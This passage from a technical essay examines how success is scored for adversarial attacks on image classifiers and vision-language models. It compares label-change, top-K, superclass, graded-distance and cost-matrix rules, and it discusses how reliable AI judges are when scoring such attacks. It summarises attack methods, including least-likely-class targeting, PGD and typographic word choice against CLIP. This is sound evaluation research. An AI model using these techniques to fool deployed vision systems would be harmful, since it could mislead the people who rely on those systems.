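That figure is hard to interpret. The judge's instructions don't specify whether two breeds of dog count as different objects, so a switch from "basenji" to "Ibizan hound" could be judged a change or not. Zini and colleagues report no human check of the judge, and no test of how often it finds a difference between two descriptions of the same unattacked picture. The success rates barely changed when the budget quadrupled, perhaps because the smallest budget was already enough, as they suggest, but a judge that reported differences too often would produce the same pattern.

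A stricter judge can give a much lower figure. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) collected 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, with one answer about an unaltered picture and the other about its attacked version. The two answers differed in 66.4% of pairs when a program compared their text, but the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated the change as substantial or complete in only 46.6%. One model, BLIP-2, accounts for a third of the pairs and never changed its answers. Without it, the figures are about 99.6% and 70%, so in roughly three in ten of the remaining pairs, the wording changed but the content changed little.

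Liu and Lao compared this judge with a labeller they call "human", but that labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, another language model. The two models' ratings of how much an answer had changed agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.50 for exact matches and 0.64 with partial credit for near misses. On about 30% of the pairs, DeepSeek rated the change one level lower than Claude did, sometimes as slight instead of substantial. The 46.6% figure depends on the boundary between those two levels, so it might have been noticeably higher with Claude as the judge.

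In targeted attacks, the judge usually scores how similar the model's description is to a description of the attacker's chosen picture. The score runs from 0 to 1, and researchers choose the threshold for success. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) sets it at 0.5. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), which attacks recent models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, also plots success on open models over a range of thresholds, so readers can see how much the success rate depends on the threshold. It instructs the judge to ignore fine detail and look for the same main subject. An untargeted score built on these instructions would probably treat two breeds of dog as the same, much as a superclass does.

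A model that answers in free form can also fail by being vague, which a classifier with 1,000 classes can't do. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that many failed targeted attacks produced vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The share of vague answers ranged from 6% for one attack on GPT-4o to 76% for another on Gemini 2.0. A judge that only checks for a change of meaning could count such an answer as an untargeted success, although the model has not mistaken the object for anything else.

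*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) checked its automated judge against human reviewers, who marked 300 answers as correct or incorrect without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 99.0% of the answers. In all three disagreements, the judge had rejected an answer that the human accepted, an error that would slightly exaggerate an attack's success. But this judge had to decide whether an answer was correct, which is probably easier than deciding whether two descriptions of a dog differ enough to matter.

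## Scoring rules for untargeted attacks and the case for each

By 2016 researchers had noticed that untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce trivial mistakes. At first they changed the attack to address this and kept the same scoring rule.

### From sled dogs to targeted attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, considered it enough to push an image away from its correct class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have a few very different classes. On ImageNet, they warned, the same attacks can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog labelled as another. They therefore aimed at the class that the model considered least likely for the unaltered image x:

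$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{y}\, p(y \mid x)$$

The attack raises the probability of the least likely class in small steps. If each pixel value may change by up to 16 in total, the attack changes it by at most 1 at a time and repeats this 20 times. In a well-trained network, the least likely class is usually very different from the correct one, so the network might label a dog as an airplane. Mopuri and colleagues later tested this attack under the name I-FGSM-LL.

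Kurakin and colleagues still scored the attack by the model's accuracy. An image counted as an error if the correct class was no longer the model's top prediction (or, in a second count, no longer in its top five), whether or not the model answered "airplane".

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine recently published defences, using untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the ImageNet defences, they gave each of 1,000 random images a random target class and reported how often the model predicted that class, along with its accuracy. They chose targeted attacks because labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman may not be a meaningful error. Random targets still allow some such errors, since about one in eight targets for a German shepherd would be another canine.

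They added that the reverse holds for defences, for which the untargeted test is harder. A model that resists attacks aimed at random classes may still be fooled by an attack that is free to produce any wrong class. For an attack, targeted success is stronger evidence, because reaching a chosen class is harder than reaching any wrong one.

Citing Athalye and colleagues, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) used only targeted attacks on ImageNet to train and test the defence they proposed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Their method trains a network on adversarial images and penalises it when its logits for an altered image differ from those for the original. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack with a budget of 16/255, up from 1.5% for the best earlier method.

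Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) objected in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that the recommendation was never meant for showing that a defence is secure. They also attacked the published models with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10. Targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and reached the chosen class 98.6% of the time, while untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from different, unreleased models.

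Both accuracies are close to zero, so the number of steps probably mattered much more than whether the attack was targeted. The episode is therefore weak evidence that targeted scoring hides flaws in practice, though the logical objection to targeted scoring still holds.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), including Kurakin and Goodfellow, give a checklist for testing defences. They recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which is which. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, so one kind may succeed where the other fails.

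Their checklist also asks researchers to state the attacker's goal, which may be any mistake, one chosen mistake, or only certain kinds of mistake. In malware detection, for instance, a defender may care only about malicious programs that the model labels benign. Carlini and colleagues write the goal as a set of altered images that count as successes. For an untargeted attack, that set is

$$A_{x,y} = \{x' \mid f(x') \neq y\}$$

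where f(x′) is the model's label for the altered image and y is the correct class. The goal of a superclass attack, f(x′) ∉ S(y), can replace that condition, so the framework already has room for the hierarchy, provided that researchers state this goal before they start.

### What benchmarks report now

The best-known comparison of defences is RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist attacks. Its founding paper, *RobustBench* (2020), chose AutoAttack as the standard test and invited researchers to submit results from attacks tailored to particular models. The leaderboard gives each model's accuracy on unaltered images and under attack.

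According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), those two numbers are still the norm. RobustBench's ImageNet list has 30 robust models, tested with a budget of 4/255. On average, they correctly label 73.12% of unaltered images and 46.69% of attacked ones. AutoAttack lowers average accuracy by 26.4 points, but the averages don't show whether the newly mislabelled dogs were labelled as other breeds or as trucks.

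Bunzel also wants better reporting, but his objection is that papers on defences rarely show how much accuracy on unattacked images a robust model loses. The robust ImageNet models score an average of 8.52 points lower than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. He proposes that researchers publish this gap as a third standard figure. It too depends only on whether the top label is correct.

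Sample code for the RobustBench software package calculates robust accuracy without recording which wrong label the model assigns to each image. It runs PGD on 50 CIFAR-10 images, checks whether each attack succeeded, and subtracts the share of successes from one, which gives a robust accuracy of 58.0%. It also returns the altered images, so a user could run the model on them again and save the new labels.

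Recent attack papers vary more in what they count as success. The 2026 review of transfer attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues counts any wrong label, while *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) requires the predicted label to fall outside a broader WordNet category that contains the true one. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) reports two success rates, one for any wrong label and one for the label the attacker intended.

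### Five ways to score the same labels

Most scoring rules fit a single formula. Let y be the correct class of an image and ŷ the model's label after the attack. The score for N images is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

where w is the weight of that mistake, and w = 0 if the label is still correct. The rules differ in how they set w.

| Rule | Weight of a wrong label | What it rewards | How to inflate the attack's score |
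|---|---|---|---|
| Any label change | Always 1 | Crossing the nearest boundary | Pick images with close rivals |
| Outside the original top K | 1 if the model did not rank the label in its top K before the attack, otherwise 0 | Reaching a class the model had discounted | Aim at the class ranked K + 1 |
| Superclass change | 1 outside the superclass, 0 inside | Leaving the group | Pick small groups |
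| Graded distance | Grows with distance in the hierarchy | Going far | Pick the most favourable distance measure |
| Cost matrix | Set separately for each pair of classes | Doing harm in one application | Set the costs after seeing the results |

Counting any label change as a success requires no grouping of classes, threshold or weighting of errors, so a researcher can adjust little except the test images. The choice of images can still affect the success rate. An attack tested only on dogs would have many similar classes to push images into, and about half of the source images in the transfer experiments of Ozbulak and colleagues changed label under ordinary noise or a change of contrast. A defender could lower the success rate by testing on a subset of ImageNet with only one breed of dog.

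Excluding the original top K classes means giving no credit for a change to any of them, which avoids the need for WordNet. If a model already ranked jackfruit second for a picture of brain coral, a change to jackfruit scores nothing. But the sixth-ranked class for a basenji may well be another dog, so at K = 5 an attack aimed at sixth place could get full credit for changing one breed to another. The rule also gives no credit for a serious error if the model had already ranked the wrong class highly. If tow truck was fourth for the basenji, changing the prediction to tow truck would score nothing.

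This dependence on the model can reverse a comparison between two networks. In the transfer counts of Ozbulak and colleagues, images of organisms fooled AlexNet 23,841 times and ViT-Base 13,952 times. The new label was outside the original top five in 13.2% of cases for AlexNet (about 3,150) and 44.4% for ViT-Base (about 6,200). If the two networks faced similar numbers of attacks, AlexNet looks 1.7 times as easy to fool when any label change counts, but ViT-Base looks twice as easy to fool under the top-five rule.

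Scores under a superclass rule depend heavily on how the classes are grouped, and a useless model can score well. For example, a network that labels every dog "basenji" has 100% superclass accuracy on dogs, and an attack can lower that only by pushing images out of the dog superclass. Yet if the 120 breeds appear in equal numbers, the network gets the breed right less than 1% of the time. Reporting ordinary accuracy on unaltered images would reveal this.

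Graded distance avoids a sharp cutoff at the superclass boundary, but it also sets how many small errors equal one large error. With the illustrative WordNet depths used earlier, the basenji has a Wu-Palmer similarity of 5/6 to the Ibizan hound and 1/3 to the tow truck. If the weight is one minus the similarity, the hound scores 1/6 and the truck 2/3, so four changes of breed count as much as one change to a truck. That ratio comes from how many levels WordNet has in each part of its tree, and nobody chose it to reflect how serious the mistakes are.

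A cost matrix can express distinctions that the other rules can't. Distance in a hierarchy is the same in both directions, but labelling malware as benign may be much worse than labelling a benign program as malware. The matrix is hard to fill in because 1,000 classes allow 999,000 possible mistakes, each of which needs a penalty. Setting penalties by group would take less work. For example, the 11 broad groups of Shamsabadi and colleagues would need 110 penalties for moves between groups and 11 for moves within them. One very large penalty can still decide the comparison, so researchers should fix the matrix before they run the attack.

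### The same two attacks under each rule

Suppose researchers test two attacks on the same 1,000 images, all of which the model initially labels correctly. Attack A fools the model on 900 images, and 700 of the new labels are in the correct superclass. Attack B fools it on 600 images, and 200 of the new labels are in the correct superclass.

A has the higher success rate by label change, 90% to B's 60%. Only 200 of A's images and 400 of B's change superclass, so B has the higher success rate by that measure, 40% to 20%.

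The other rules need a few more assumptions. Suppose 500 of A's new labels and 300 of B's were in the model's original top five. For graded distance, suppose each new label inside the superclass counts as 1/6 and each one outside it as 2/3. For the cost matrix, suppose the images show poisonous mushrooms and the model is used in an app for foragers. Among the new labels inside the superclass, 300 of A's and 50 of B's are edible species. The matrix assigns 100 to each of these mistakes and 1 to every other mistake.

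| Rule | Attack A | Attack B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any label change | 90% | 60% | A |
| Outside the original top five | 40% | 30% | A |
| Superclass change | 20% | 40% | B |
| Graded distance | 0.25 | 0.30 | B |
| Cost matrix, per image | 30.6 | 5.55 | A |

The top-five rule favours A here because many of its images went to related classes that the model had ranked low. Excluding the top classes is therefore no substitute for a superclass score, even though highly ranked classes are often related to the correct class.

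A single number settles the choice between A and B for anyone who weighs mistakes only by superclass. Let a change outside the superclass weigh 1 and a change inside it weigh v. The totals are then

$$A: 200 + 700v \qquad B: 400 + 200v$$

A and B score equally at v = 0.4. A reader should prefer A if they think a change of breed is more than 40% as bad as a change to an unrelated class, and B if they think it is less than 40% as bad. The graded weights above imply v = 0.25, so B ranks higher under them.

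A milder reversal has occurred with real attacks. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, DeepFool changed more labels than ColorFool (98.3% against 91.7%), but ColorFool moved more images to a different group (40.0% against 35.8%). The two attacks alter images in very different ways, so these results are weak evidence of which is better in general, but they show that the scoring rule can determine which attack ranks first.

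Another option is to divide the number of images that leave their superclass by the number of fooled images, which gives 22% for A and 67% for B. This share is useful for describing where fooled images go, but it is a poor score because an attack that fooled the model on only three images would get 100% if all three left their superclass.

### The case for counting every label change

Mopuri and colleagues acknowledge that robustness, in its plainest sense, means that a small change to the input does not change the output. By this definition, a switch from basenji to Ibizan hound is a full failure, because the model gives a different answer for the same animal.

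Counting every label change as a success is also the cautious choice. If no perturbation within the budget can change an image's label, none can move it out of its superclass either, so a model's true superclass accuracy under attack can't be lower than its true class accuracy. But an image that can't be moved out of its superclass may still be moved to another class within it. Under attack, Ma and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a superclass accuracy of 72% and a class accuracy of 48%. A buyer who saw only the superclass figure would overestimate how often the model classifies images correctly under attack.

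The third argument is that a shared rule makes scores comparable. All 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench are scored on the same classes with the same definition of an error. If researchers chose their own groups, their scores might be hard to compare. With Kumano and colleagues' 558 groups, an ordinary attack moved about 85% of the correctly grouped images out of their superclass. Basic iterative attacks changed the group of only about 40% of images when Shamsabadi and colleagues used 11 groups. The networks, budgets and stopping rules also differed, but the number of groups must explain part of the gap.

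A fixed public grouping would weaken that objection. Publishing the labels would also weaken it, because readers could then apply their own groups. Label change would still be the only one of the five rules that needs no groups, hierarchy, ranking or penalties.

Finally, the people who test a model often can't know which confusions will matter to its users. Wang and colleagues (2025) count every misclassification for this reason. They argue that any error might do harm in critical settings, such as when a system mistakes one road sign for another.

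One attack on a version of CLIP wrote a word from ImageNet's labels on each of 579 pictures, using each word at most once. The best strategies chose the word whose representation in CLIP was most similar to the picture's, and raised the success rate by 21% over choosing words at random. For example, a picture of a dragonfly got the word "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, and CLIP then gave it that label.

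A strategy that looks for similar words will often lead to related classes, so its advantage over random words might shrink or disappear under a superclass score. Not every match was related in meaning. In one case, the label changed from pizza to sidewinder, a snake. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the new labels stayed in the same superclass.

The road-sign argument is also about possible harm, but the experiment used ordinary ImageNet pictures. Wang and colleagues say they compare success rates without interpreting them for any real setting. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss related labels in advance, but it doesn't show that all confusions are equally harmful, and a plain count gives them all the same weight.

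Zhao and Larson, two of the three authors, had taken nearly the opposite position in 2022. With Dang, they proposed that a picture of a mug should count as adversarial if a classifier calls it a turnip but not if it calls it a cup. But they also let the required distance depend on the application, so the two papers are compatible if the right rule also depends on it.

### The case for the hierarchy

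Ozbulak and colleagues start from security, the reason people study adversarial images. They ask whether confusing two brown breeds of dog should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident. They also ask how an adversarial success differs from a mistake that a model might plausibly make anyway.

Their main complaint is that many papers cite untargeted transfer rates as evidence for new attacks without examining the new labels. Researchers use these rates because targeted transfer on ImageNet rarely succeeds. If most of the new labels are closely related to the correct ones, a high rate may exaggerate the danger. Mopuri and colleagues similarly worry that policy makers outside the field who see only a high fooling rate may conclude that the classifiers are cruder than they are.

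This is a strong argument for publishing which classes the attacked images end up in, but a weaker one for treating related labels as harmless. In the road-sign example, a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign may cause an accident, but a rule that ignores mistakes within a superclass would not count the error, because both are road signs. ImageNet can't test this confusion because it has only one class for street signs.

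ImageNet's fungi include gyromitra, a genus of false morels with poisonous species, and hen-of-the-woods, which people eat. Mistaking gyromitra for hen-of-the-woods is a small error in the WordNet hierarchy, but it could be fatal in a foraging app. A superclass score would ignore such confusions, and they may be common. Wen and colleagues' figures suggest that about 62% of ordinary mistakes on fungi stay among fungi.

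A wrong label can also be harmless even if it is unrelated in meaning to the correct one. If a picture of eggnog in a bowl is labeled "mixing bowl", someone who searches their photographs for a bowl will be glad to find it.

In all these cases, the harm depends on whether the person or system using the model would act differently on the two labels. An album that sorts photographs into pets and vehicles treats a basenji and an Ibizan hound alike, so a superclass score suits it, but a breed registry has to tell them apart. A car has to respond differently to almost every sign. A forager has to separate at least the edible mushrooms from the poisonous ones, and that division doesn't match any hierarchy based on biology or word meanings.

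Grouping labels by what the user does with them would keep the simplicity of a superclass score without assuming that similar things are equally safe. Such groups amount to a cost matrix of zeros and ones. Mopuri and colleagues partly accept this idea when they let the Wu-Palmer threshold vary between household, commercial and military uses. A threshold can make the rule stricter or more lenient overall, but it can't single out the poisonous mushrooms, because any threshold that counts a change between two fungi as an error also counts every change between less similar classes.

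Scoring by the hierarchy is easier to justify when no particular application is specified, as is usual for ImageNet, because a cost matrix would then be guesswork. Across many possible uses, labelling a dog as a truck is probably more disruptive on average than labelling it as a similar breed. WordNet can support that rough judgement over thousands of images, even though it is unreliable for particular pairs of classes. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to study robustness: stopping real attackers, finding a system's worst case and measuring progress toward human abilities. The hierarchy seems most relevant to the third, because a person who mixes up two breeds still knows that both are dogs.

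### What a report should publish

Readers with the labels can apply any of the five rules themselves, so the most useful thing to publish is a file with one row for each image and attack.

| Recorded for each image | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|
| Correct class and label after the attack | Label change, superclass change, graded distance and cost |
| The model's ranking before the attack | Whether the new label was already in the top K |
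| Rank of the correct class after the attack | How far the attack pushed it down |
| Size of the change to the image | How large a change each kind of mistake needed |

The whole validation set takes 50,000 rows per attack, which is a small file. Researchers could instead publish a more compact table of how often each class became each other class, which would support every rule except the one based on the original ranking.

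The summary in the paper itself should give at least the fooling rate, the share of all images that left the superclass, and the share of fooled images that did so. It should compare the last figure with the share expected if wrong labels were random and with the share among the model's ordinary mistakes on unaltered images. The researchers should also name the grouping and say how they selected the images.

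The loss, the number of steps, the budget, and whether the attack stops at the first wrong label all affect where images end up. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report all the settings and a curve of success rate against budget. Plotting two curves on the same axes, one for any label change and one for leaving the superclass, would show how much larger a perturbation the second goal needs. For attacks with no fixed budget, such as DeepFool, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the perturbation, because such an attack should always succeed eventually.

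To show that a model resists superclass changes, researchers have to run a separate attack that tries to cause them, because saved labels aren't enough. The checklist includes the more general requirement that researchers adapt the attack's loss to the mistake they want to cause.

When researchers run several attacks, Carlini and colleagues advise them to take the worst result for each image before averaging. With weighted mistakes, this becomes

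$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a}\, w\big(y_i, f(a(x_i))\big)$$

where a(x_i) is the version of image i that attack a produces. Suppose that one attack turns the basenji into an Ibizan hound and a second turns it into a tow truck. By label change, the first attack already settles the matter, and a program can save time by skipping the second. By superclass change, only the second attack succeeds, so a program that drops each image after its first wrong label would record the hound and never find the truck.
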